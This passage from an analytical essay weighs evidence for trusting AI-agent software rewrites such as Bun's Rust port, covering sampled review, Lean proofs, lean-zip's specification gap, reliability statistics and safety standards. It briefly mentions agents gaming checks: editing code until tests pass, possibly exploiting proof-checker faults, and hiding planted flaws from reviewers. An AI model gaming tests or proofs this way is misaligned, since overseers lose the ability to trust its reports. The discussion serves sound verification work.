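Reading code also teaches people how it works, which they need to know when something breaks. The evidence on whether AI weakens this knowledge is mixed. Of two studies cited by He et al., one by Martin-Lopez et al. found that AI assistance reduced developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. The other, an experiment by Borg et al., found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI assistance.

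Neither result settles the question for a large rewrite, because people in these studies worked with an assistant and knew at least some of the code. The maintainers in METR's study often rejected agents' patches for poor quality, but they were judging small changes that they wouldn't have to maintain. Bun's maintainers have an advantage because the Rust code closely follows Zig code they already knew.

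Bun's maintainers have made hundreds of fixes to the rewritten program since the August release, but that doesn't show that people could do the work alone. Kelley mentions that RoboBun, an automated account, had become Bun's most active contributor even before the rewrite. If maintainers need a particular model to repair a program, they may be unable to fix it when that model is unavailable, as Fable was for a time under US export controls. An owner could test for this dependence by asking maintainers to find and fix the same planted faults in the old and new versions without agents, and comparing how long they take.

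### Reviewing the process and a sample

Sumner preferred to correct the agents' instructions rather than their code. On this view, a person's time is best spent on the porting guide, the reviewers' instructions and samples of the resulting code.

There is a good argument for having people review a sample of the translated code and improve the translation rules, rather than check every line. If agents translate a certain Zig pattern wrongly in 500 places, a person who reads a modest sample will probably find at least one of the errors. A better rule can then fix all 500, whereas a line-by-line reviewer would have to recognise the fault each time.

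Reviewing a random sample of functions can easily miss a fault that occurs only once. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen functions and find no faults, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all functions are faulty. If 0.3% were faulty, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. In a program with 40,000 functions, roughly the number Bun would have at 20 lines each, up to about 120 could still be faulty.

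This also assumes that the reviewers recognise every faulty function they read. If they recognise only a third, the code could contain about 360 faulty functions even though they found none in the sample.

Reviewing a random sample of functions can easily miss rare faults. If Bun's 19 known regressions had each been in a different function, a random sample of 1,000 of the 40,000 functions would have had a 62% chance of missing all of them. To rule out ten or more faulty functions with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to check a random sample of more than 10,000, about a quarter of the program, and find no faults.

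A sample also estimates how many functions are faulty, not how much harm they could do. The missing option in Ubuntu's `date` was one fault in one command, but it stopped automatic updates on affected machines. Reviewers can allow for this by reading all the code that handles hostile input, deletes data or calls C libraries, and sampling the rest. They then need to estimate the fault rate of the sampled code separately, because it may differ from that of the riskier code.

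These calculations cover only honest mistakes. A deliberately planted flaw is harder to catch because its author can hide it where reviewers are least likely to look.

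## Formal proof

A proof covers every input that its theorem describes, so it works against deliberately hidden flaws as well as accidental ones. De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that an attacker can study a test suite and plant a fault that the tests miss, but a specification defines correct behaviour independently of the AI that wrote the code. De Moura created Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them, so he has an interest in its success.

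### What a checked proof establishes

The first step is to write the claim as a theorem in a formal language. A proof is a series of steps that each follow a rule of logic, and in Lean a small program called the kernel checks them all. For a function that removes the minus sign from a 32-bit integer, the theorem might be that the result is never negative. This theorem has no proof, because the lowest 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648 and the highest is 2,147,483,647, so the lowest has no positive counterpart. An attempted proof fails at that number, and the programmer must change the function or limit the theorem to the other 4,294,967,295 inputs.

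Once the proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to read it. The theorem is just as true if a language model failed a hundred times before finding the proof, or if the proof is incomprehensible. People still have to read the theorem, which is usually much shorter than the code.

Every proof also relies on things it doesn't prove, which together form its trusted base. For a typical program these include the kernel, the compiler, the language's runtime, the operating system and the hardware. If one of them doesn't behave as the proof assumes, the program can fail even though the proof is valid.

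The owner of a rewrite can try to prove that the new program meets a specification, or that each translated piece is equivalent to its original, which is called translation validation. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that always succeeds at either, but both can work on particular programs.

A rewrite can meet a specification without being equivalent to the old code. Bun's old code ignored a stray odd byte at the end of UTF-16 text. If a specification covered only valid text, a decoder that rejected the damaged text could still satisfy it. An equivalence proof would require the new decoder to ignore the byte too.

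### Checking a translation of one function

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it, so it needs the middle of two positions. Suppose the old program calculates this in C:

```c
uint32_t middle(uint32_t low, uint32_t high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

An agent translates it into Rust but writes the formula differently:

```rust
fn middle(low: u32, high: u32) -> u32 {
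    low + (high - low) / 2
}
```

A translation-validation tool could compare them as follows:

1. State the assumptions. Both positions are 32-bit whole numbers that can't be negative, and `low` is never greater than `high`.
2. Turn each function into a formula. In C, a sum that reaches 2^32 wraps around to 0, like an old car's mileage counter, so the tool must include this in the C formula. Under the assumptions, nothing in the Rust version can wrap.
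3. Ask a solver for values that give different results. It could answer that both positions are 2,147,483,648. Their sum is exactly 2^32, so the C version returns 0, while the Rust version returns 2,147,483,648.
4. Decide which version is right. The middle of two equal positions is that same position, so the C version is wrong. If the program's lists are always much shorter than this, the developer can add the assumption that both positions are below 2,147,483,648.
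5. Ask the solver again. The sum can no longer wrap. If `high` is `low` plus some distance d, the C version calculates (2 × low + d) / 2 and the Rust version low + d / 2, which are equal after rounding down. The solver finds no difference, and this settles about 2.3 × 10^18 pairs of inputs. Testing a billion pairs a second would take 73 years.
6. Check the callers. Every piece of code that calls `middle` must now guarantee the assumptions, so the tool has to prove that too.

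Step 6 is easy to overlook in a review, and the flaw in Rust Binder came from an unchecked assumption of this kind. A proof would have been incomplete until someone showed that no other part of the driver violated that assumption.

Loops are harder, because they can run any number of times. The tool needs a statement that relates the two versions, such as "both have added up the same entries and have the same total". It proves that the statement is true at the start and that each pass keeps it true, so it is also true at the end. Finding such statements is often the hard part, though it should be easier for a port, which keeps most of the old loops, than for a reimplementation. Agents can suggest statements, and the tool rejects any that don't hold.

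So far this has worked on small programs, such as the short C-to-Rust translations on which Kim, Ryu and Hong tested their prover. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to prove fast assembly code equivalent to simple functions in Lean, so that a program could safely use the assembly. The attempt succeeded for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several language models could make it work for larger ones.

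A full equivalence proof of the release builds would have exposed all four published kinds of regression in Bun, but the tools for such proofs are far from able to handle half a million lines of Zig.

### lean-zip

The best-known rewrite with a proof, lean-zip, took the first route. It is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude do the conversion in early 2026. Ten agents did the work, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

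De Moura describes four steps. The agents wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. In the fourth step, still unfinished in February, they were writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one. The main theorem, in simplified notation, is:

```
for all data smaller than 1 GiB, and every compression level:
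    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The 1 GiB limit comes from the agents' proof, not from zlib. The proof relied on a cap on the number of steps, and the agents chose a size limit that made the proof work. A later version, shown in a June talk by Lean's developers (2026), lets the caller set the maximum output size instead.

Claude had no special training in proofs. De Moura says it worked with "minimal human guidance", but he doesn't report the cost, the hours people spent or the decisions they made. lean-zip was new in how much of the work agents did, but not in its subject, since Senjak (2018) had already formalised Deflate, the compression format that zlib uses, in a doctoral thesis.

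De Moura also writes that passing zlib's tests confirmed that the two programs behave alike. That claim is too strong, for the same reasons that Bun's test results were inconclusive. The main theorem shows that two Lean functions work together, but it doesn't mention the C code, so it can't show that lean-zip produces the same compressed files as zlib or reports the same errors.

### A compressor that doesn't compress

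The following program also satisfies the theorem:

```
compress(data, level) = data
decompress(data)      = data
```

Decompressing the "compressed" data gives back the original because the compression and decompression functions both return their input unchanged, which takes one line to prove. The difference between what a theorem requires and what people want is called the specification gap.

lean-zip itself doesn't have this problem. The do-nothing program would fail zlib's tests immediately, and kirancodes.me reports that lean-zip's other proofs cover the Deflate format, its Huffman codes (which give common symbols short codes) and a checksum. But the June talk summarised the project by showing only the round-trip theorem and stating that the AI "proved the code correct". Someone who saw only that theorem couldn't know whether the program compresses anything.

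A second theorem could require the output to follow the published format, as the standard, Deutsch's *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, already requires of compressors. That theorem would rule out the do-nothing program, but not a program that wraps the data in a valid Deflate file without making it smaller, which the format allows. A third theorem would have to cover size, but it couldn't require every file to shrink, because there are fewer short files than long ones and some would have to share a compressed form. Somebody would have to decide which files should shrink, and by how much. For this property, measuring the program on a collection of typical files is more useful than a theorem.

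Project Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes cases that the published standard doesn't settle, which came up when its author wrote a decompressor from the standard alone. Whoever writes a formal specification has to choose how to handle each one. If zlib handles a case differently, existing users may depend on what zlib does.

### Faults outside the proofs

In April, a blogger at kirancodes.me asked Claude to attack lean-zip. He had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't see that the code had proofs and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using sanitizers to detect memory errors. After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two other faults.

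One bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. The code used the file size listed in the archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive could list a file as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. The largest 64-bit number is 2^64 − 1, and adding 24 makes it wrap around to 23. If an archive listed this size, the runtime reserved a block of 23 bytes and then tried to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into it. Lean's release notes (2026) list a fix on 14 April. The fault could have affected any Lean program that let an outsider choose such a size, even if its developers had proved theorems about the program.

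The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it isn't mainly a test of the theorems, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, proved or not, and fuzzers that look for crashes don't check whether a file decompresses to the right contents. The better lesson is that both faults were outside what the agents had proved.

Older evidence shows the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, the generator that later exposed faults in Carlini's compiler. According to a summary on kirancodes.me, they found bugs in the unproved front end but none in the proved optimisations. This is some of the best evidence for formal proof, because Csmith tests for the kind of fault that CompCert's proof rules out.

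In 2017, however, Fonseca and colleagues found faults in three distributed systems (ones that run across several machines) that their developers had proved correct. The faults lay in the proofs' assumptions about things outside them. A proof of a runtime would need far more of these assumptions than a proof of a compiler, because a runtime constantly deals with files, networks, threads and other people's libraries.

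The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. On 28 July 2026, Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a kernel fault that let a malicious program prove any statement, including false ones. An independent checker, nanoda, had a different fault instead, and a single malicious proof could exploit both.

Six weeks later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a translation fault in Lean itself, outside the kernel. Lean has a logical definition of each function, which proofs use, and compiled code, which runs. For one function that extracts part of a text, the two gave different results when the requested position was extremely distant. The definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. By using both results in one proof, the researchers could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a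 contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to depend on such faults. But an agent rewarded for every accepted proof might find and use one, just as agents have found ways to pass tests without doing the job. Owners can reduce the risk by running several checkers and listing each proof's assumptions. For the false proof of Fermat's theorem, that list included an extra assumption because the proof relied on the compiler.

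### How much models can prove

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest benchmark, a collection of 12,504 formal specifications, and tests whether models can write code with proofs. The models usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for proving Rust code, and 27% in Lean. In Dafny and Verus, a solver does many of the proof steps automatically. The three sets of tasks weren't identical, so the differences between the languages may be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

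Most tasks involved a single function, such as adding two binary numbers. Models improved quickly on an older, easier task, in which they were given a finished Dafny program and only had to complete the proof. Their success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. For Lean and Verus, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that researchers haven't settled on a standard benchmark, which makes progress harder to track.

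Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects based on real software, including blockchain protocols and distributed systems. The projects averaged 17 functions to write and 63 specifications to prove. The best agent fully solved 27 projects, and ten were not fully solved by any agent. On the hardest projects, the best agent proved none of the specifications.

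Agents struggled most with properties that involve several modules, such as a rule that all parts of a protocol must agree. They tried to prove each specification separately, when they needed to prove more general results first. Being free to choose the code helped on easier projects, because agents could write code that was easy to prove correct, but on harder projects, changes to the code broke proofs elsewhere.

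Individual projects have gone further, usually with an expert in charge. De Moura's *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026) describes how ten agents built a small programming language with five proved optimisations in a weekend. De Moura says he wrote none of its 7,400 lines. Lean's developers describe how the researcher Ilya Sergey used Claude on a proof of the part of the Move language that checks how programs use references. He finished its 39,000 lines in 27 working days and estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without Claude. Claude handled the routine parts, but new proof strategies still needed a person. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code can complete many difficult steps alone but needs an expert to manage the project.

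### Is proof now cheap enough?

The main objection to formal proof used to be the amount of work it required. According to ImperialViolet, the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a famous proof, spent about ten times as long on proving as on designing and programming. They also wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

ImperialViolet tested how much of this work models can now do, using a decompressor written in Lean for Zstandard, another compression format. The decompressor builds a table of states in which each state leads to a range of others. A fast decompressor depends on facts such as "for every symbol and every target state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads to the target". In C, such a fact can at best be written in a comment. Several models proved four facts of this kind in about 20 minutes, using a small part of a $20 monthly subscription.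 They had to change the decompressor's code to make the proofs easier.

De Moura expects this to make proof practical for ordinary software, and the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann has made a similar prediction. They argue in part that a wrong proof does little harm, because the checker rejects it. Since specifications are hard to write, de Moura suggests using a slow, simple program that is obviously correct as the specification and proving the fast program equivalent to it. For a port, the old program could serve as the specification, though half a million lines of Zig are neither simple nor obviously correct.

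At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a proof for Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig would take about 10.7 million lines. Anthropic reports that Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 in 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that length alone wouldn't prevent a proof of Bun.

Fermat's theorem, however, fits in one sentence, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Bun has no agreed specification, and even Node.js's documentation is in ordinary English. A complete specification could be nearly as long as the program, and people would have to check it without a proof.

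Such checking is hard even for much smaller specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their benchmark by hand, then let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed.

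Some proof systems now check for such gaps automatically. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes one, AxDafny, that rejects a program if its specification guarantees nothing or only something that is always true. An owner could go further and use a form of mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking the program and checking whether an agent can still prove the theorem. Replacing both functions in lean-zip's round-trip theorem with ones that do nothing would have revealed the gap at once.

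Concurrency and foreign libraries are the other large obstacles. De Moura concedes that zlib is an easy case, because it does one thing at a time and has a clear standard. He points to Veil, which can prove properties of distributed protocols for any number of machines. Veil uncovered an inconsistency in an earlier verification of one protocol that two other tools had missed. But a protocol is a design for exchanging messages, so a proof about it doesn't cover the threads, locks and shared memory in a program that uses it.

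The tool Aeneas translates safe Rust code into Lean, where people or agents can prove theorems about it. Google's developers are extending this to unsafe code by having programmers state what each unsafe operation needs and guarantees. If the operation can't be examined in Lean, as with a call into a C library, the statement becomes an unproven assumption. Many of Bun's unsafe blocks would produce such assumptions. If one of them wrongly stated that libuv no longer needs a pipe's address once the pipe closes, a proof based on it could be valid while Rust and libuv still freed the same memory twice.

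Each change to proved code could also require a new proof, though agents may be able to write most of these. The June talk quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's proofs for its cryptographic library SymCrypt, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Cryptography has unusually precise specifications, so this pace may not carry over to a runtime.

### What is within reach in a runtime

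The following judgements assume a team with at least one person experienced in proofs:

| Part of the runtime | What a team could try to prove now | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Text encodings, checksums, compression | Correct results for all valid inputs | Undocumented treatment of damaged input; speed |
| Cryptographic functions | Agreement with published standards | Leaks through timing, unless a separate proof covers them |
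| Small data structures, such as Bun's filename table | No access outside the table; same capacity as before | Whether the old limits were sensible |
| Parsers for configuration files | No crash, and an end to every run | Whether users rely on odd results; stack use |
| Unsafe blocks | That the surrounding code meets each block's stated conditions | Whether the C or C++ code behaves as stated |
| Event loop and threads | Properties of a simplified model | Whether the real code follows the model |
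| JavaScript engine and C libraries | Very little | Nearly everything |

The first three rows suit agents best because the components are small and most of their intended behavior is already documented. They also handle a lot of untrusted data, so proofs about them are worth more than their small share of the code suggests. Two of Bun's published regressions were in components like these, one in the filename table and the other in the UTF-16 conversion. Trying to prove that the new table holds as many names as the old one would have exposed the placeholder without an enormous test project.

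A team would normally have to prove the Rust code itself correct rather than move these parts to Lean. ImperialViolet's Lean decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one, and users of a runtime would notice a slowdown that large. Proofs about ordinary Rust are possible, since SymCrypt's verifiers work on the code as engineers write it.

The event loop, the threads and the calls into JavaScriptCore are harder to verify, and memory errors kept appearing there in Bun. Lean's developers say their method for turning code and specifications into proof tasks "has not scaled so far", and they have built new foundations for it. In early tests, these made one verifier faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks. Faster tools would make it easier to prove so many theorems, but somebody must still work out which rules Bun's threads should follow.

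## Failure-free use and the standards for critical software

Real use exercises parts of a program that proofs can't yet cover, such as Bun's threads and its calls into C libraries. Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Willison concluded a month later that this put the port on millions of devices. A long period without failures is evidence that a program is reliable, and simple algebra shows how strong that evidence is.

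### Zero failures in n uses

Suppose every use of a program has the same chance p of failing, and no use affects another. A use could be a session, a web request or a flight. The chance that n uses in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit for p, we find the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3 / n
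```

If p were larger than 3/n, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

After a million sessions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per million sessions. If users start ten million sessions a day, that limit allows up to 30 failures a day. A fault that affects one session in ten million has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first million sessions.

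The formula works only if the uses are a random sample from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input and condition occurs in real use. A million failure-free sessions on web servers are therefore poor evidence about a bundler.

An often-quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of flight. Using hours instead of sessions, the formula requires three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. A million machines running continuously would take 125 days. A popular runtime could accumulate that many hours, but only by exposing all its users to any catastrophic faults it contains.

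The same formula can't be meaningfully applied to Bun's 1,386,826 passed assertions, though it would give a limit of about 2 failures per million uses. Developers chose the tests, so the tests aren't a random sample of what users do. Many assertions also share a test, so they don't succeed or fail independently. Above all, the agents kept changing the code until every test passed, so a clean result was guaranteed whenever they stopped. Running the suite another thousand times would add over a billion passed assertions but very little new information.

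### Why testing alone isn't enough for the highest targets

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that nobody can show very high reliability by testing alone. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which works out to one failure every 10^10 hours on average. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

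Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which testers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first removal and the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For a slower system that receives only one input a day, the wait would be about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second.

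Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters on one machine, but on a million machines running continuously it would cause about 200 errors a year.

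They also worked out what someone who starts with no opinion about a program can conclude from a run without failures. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. To have the same chance of a billion hours without failure, that person would first have to see a billion. Anyone who wants to claim more than the test hours support needs good reasons beyond the testing.

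Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now run far more simulated tests, but point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test oracle is right. They also deny that their argument sets one numerical limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in all.

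### What evidence from before the test can add

An assessor usually knows something about a program before it runs, for instance that it has a proof or that a similar program has worked well. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component has no faults at all, and wants to show that it fails less than once in a million uses. In the worst case, the other 10% corresponds to a failure rate just above that limit. After n clean uses, the assessor's confidence is at least:

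```
0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.000001)^n)
```

This reaches 95% after about 750,000 clean uses, a quarter of the three million that the simple formula requires. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a version of this method for self-driving cars, which would otherwise need an infeasible number of test miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that the method could make testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

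The 90% is hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests starting with the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be free of faults. Large rewrites by agents have no such record yet, and the published ones aren't a fair sample. Even a perfect record would have to be long. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to a formula in the 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini. Ten successful rewrites out of ten would give 92%.

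A small doubt about strong evidence can also greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) considered a proof that a system fails once in ten million missions. If an engineer is 90% sure the proof is right, and the system would fail once in a hundred missions if the proof is wrong, the overall chance of failure is about one in a thousand per mission, nearly all of it due to the 10% doubt. A second, weaker argument that holds even if the proof is wrong can therefore be very valuable.

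The outcomes of separate uses may also be correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the earlier evidence is weak, more clean runs can even lower an assessor's worst-case confidence. A very long series of clean runs would also occur if successes came in long streaks, and it would then reveal little about how often the program fails overall.

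### Conditions that real use breaks

Users differ, so the experience of one group, such as Claude Code's users, is only partly relevant to another. Researchers have quantified this for self-driving cars.

In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the assessor starts with 80% confidence in a vehicle. After 200 clean test scenarios in a new setting, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9%, and more scenarios from the old setting add hardly anything.

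Many failures also go unreported. If users report only a share s of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after n uses without a report is 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n. If users report one failure in a hundred, the failure rate could still be as high as one in about 3,300 after a million sessions without a report. The share is probably lowest for wrong results that look right, such as those from Ubuntu's `date` command, because users often don't notice them.

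Reports can also leave out details needed to assess the software. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. Records that count the monitor's failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A count of a runtime's crashes can mislead in a similar way if it doesn't show which crashes lost data.

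Each update partly restarts the count of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Bun 1.4.1 came out 15 days after 1.4.0, and collecting three billion hours on one version in that time would take 8.3 million machines running it continuously. The hours on the earlier version are still some evidence about the new one, particularly for code that the update didn't touch, but the formula can't include them.

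The chance of failure may also change while a program runs. A million short sessions can't rule out a fault that appears only in a long one, such as the old bundler's memory leak.

The formula doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers search for the inputs that make the software fail. Years of normal traffic might never have exposed vinext's faulty login check, but an attacker who knows an address that gets past it will succeed every time.

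### Releasing in stages

Owners can limit the harm from undiscovered faults by releasing software in stages. A small share of users gets the new version first, and the owner widens the release only while crash rates and other measurements stay good. Bun's developers offered the port as a preview, or "canary", build before the stable release.

Suppose the owner of a program with a million users releases a rewrite to 1% of them first. A fault that affects one user in 5,000 would affect two of these 10,000 users on average, and has an 86% chance of affecting at least one. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 has a 10% chance of appearing at this stage, but would affect about ten users after the full release.

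Small increases in common failures are hard to detect too. If the old version crashes in 0.10% of sessions and the new one in 0.11%, the owner needs roughly 1.6 million sessions of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first users should also resemble the rest, but volunteers who install preview builds may have newer machines and more patience than the average customer.

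*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives this practice a mathematical basis. Each period of safe operation supports a modest claim about the next one, so the owner can expand use while keeping the estimated risk acceptable. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that airliners already enter service in a similar way. About 1,000 test flights can't justify confidence in the tens of millions of flights that a successful type will make, but they may be enough for a small fleet's first six months. Safe operation in those months then helps to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

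Automatic rollback returns users to the old version when a measurement crosses a limit. This can shorten an outage from hours to minutes, but only for faults that the measurements detect. The owner must also still be able to reach the machines, and Ubuntu's `date` fault interfered with that.

Both of Cloudflare's outages began with changes to data or configuration, so staging new versions of the proxy wouldn't have prevented them. Owners need to stage those changes as well.

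The old version has to remain usable for as long as users may need it. The team therefore has to fix newly discovered security flaws in two codebases, which is a lot of work for a team that started the rewrite to get away from the old one. Bun 1.3.14 was the last version written in Zig, and the longer a user stays on it, the more known flaws it is likely to contain.

Some harm remains after a rollback. If the new version wrote wrong values into a database, the old version will read them. Rolling back also won't restore deleted files, undo a password leak or refund a customer who was charged twice. The old version may be unable to read files the new one saved in a different format. Backups help with lost data, but a fault that corrupts a few records a day may damage weeks of backups before anyone notices. The owner of a database such as pgrust therefore needs stronger evidence before letting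 it write real data than the owner of a tool that only prints text needs before using it.

### Aviation: requirements, traceability and tools

DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, relies mainly on evidence about how people developed and checked the software. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. According to Rushby and colleagues, Level A, the most critical, has 71 objectives, and Level D has 26.

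One of the main demands is traceability, which means developers must be able to go from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. If Bun had a written requirement for the capacity of its filename table, reviewers could have checked the placeholder of 64 against it. But the rule would complicate a faithful port. The line that ignores an odd byte in UTF-16 text exists because the old program behaved that way, and somebody would have to decide whether to make that behavior a requirement.

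DO-178C also requires developers to qualify a tool, that is, show that it is dependable enough for its job, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. An agent could therefore write code without qualification if developers put all of that code through the standard's normal checks. An agent that replaced a required human review would need qualification. Qualifying a language model would be difficult because it can give different answers to the same question and has no precise specification.

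These objectives don't measure a failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993 and 2011) have long criticised this. In their summary of the previous edition's position, a very low failure probability is required, nobody can prove it, and so the certifiers use some other, insufficient method. Rushby and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation. If the checks give a probability c that the software has no serious fault, and faulty software fails on any one flight with probability f, then:

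```
chance of n flights without failure = c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)^n
```

With c at 99%, the result never falls below 99%, however many flights there are. Checks on paper could therefore support a claim about an aircraft's whole lifetime. The paper presents this as a theory to test and proposes asking certifiers what values of c they consider realistic.

The theory is of little help for Bun as a whole. Bun's release notes list new faults every few weeks, so nobody could claim a high probability that the current version has none. The theory could help with a small component, such as a checksum function with a proof of correctness, where such a claim is at least plausible.

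### Industrial safety: "proven in use"

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in most industries and has four safety integrity levels, the fourth being the strictest. It lets developers use existing software partly on the basis of its operating history, an argument known as "proven in use".

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain why such arguments usually fail under the 2010 edition. They describe a typical client who wants to use an operating system at level 3 and has logs of about 100 million hours with no recorded failures. The simple formula requires about 30 million. But the client would also have to show that the logs recorded every failure, that the failure rate is constant, and that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones.

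"The same" here means identical. Some critical programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. If the logs never contain this combination but the new plant occasionally produces it, the program will fail there despite its perfect record. Conditions outside the recorded inputs can matter too. In one case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

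Failure-free use is even harder to rely on as evidence for a rewrite, because the old program accumulated the operating hours. Those hours support the new program only if there is good evidence that the two behave alike, which is what the owner is trying to establish. The port's own hours in Claude Code would also be weak evidence that it would work in a factory controller, where the inputs are very different.

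### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them, so that a reviewer can attack each part. Many safety regimes use them. Here is a small one for the function that caused one of Bun's regressions:

- Claim: the new UTF-16 conversion returns the same text as the old one for every input that users send.
- Argument: both versions gave the same result on a large, representative set of inputs.
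- Evidence: the log of a comparison on a million files.
- Doubt: did the set include damaged files with an odd number of bytes?

Some approaches require the writer of an assurance case to record such doubts, which specialists call defeaters. Salako and Muhammad give Assurance 2.0 as an example in their survey of methods for autonomous systems. The requirement is sensible because the writer usually wants the product approved. An assurance case adds no evidence of its own, and a neat document can make weak evidence look better than it is. In a rewrite, the case would mainly help show which claims are supported by tests, which by review, and which have no support.

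### Which rules apply to a runtime

None of these safety standards applies to Bun merely because many programs depend on it. DO-178C applies to software in certified aircraft. According to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011), IEC 61508 generally covers everything except avionics and medical equipment, but it applies only to systems that perform a safety function. An engineer who built Bun into such a system would have to justify that choice, and Bun's developers would have no duty to supply the evidence.

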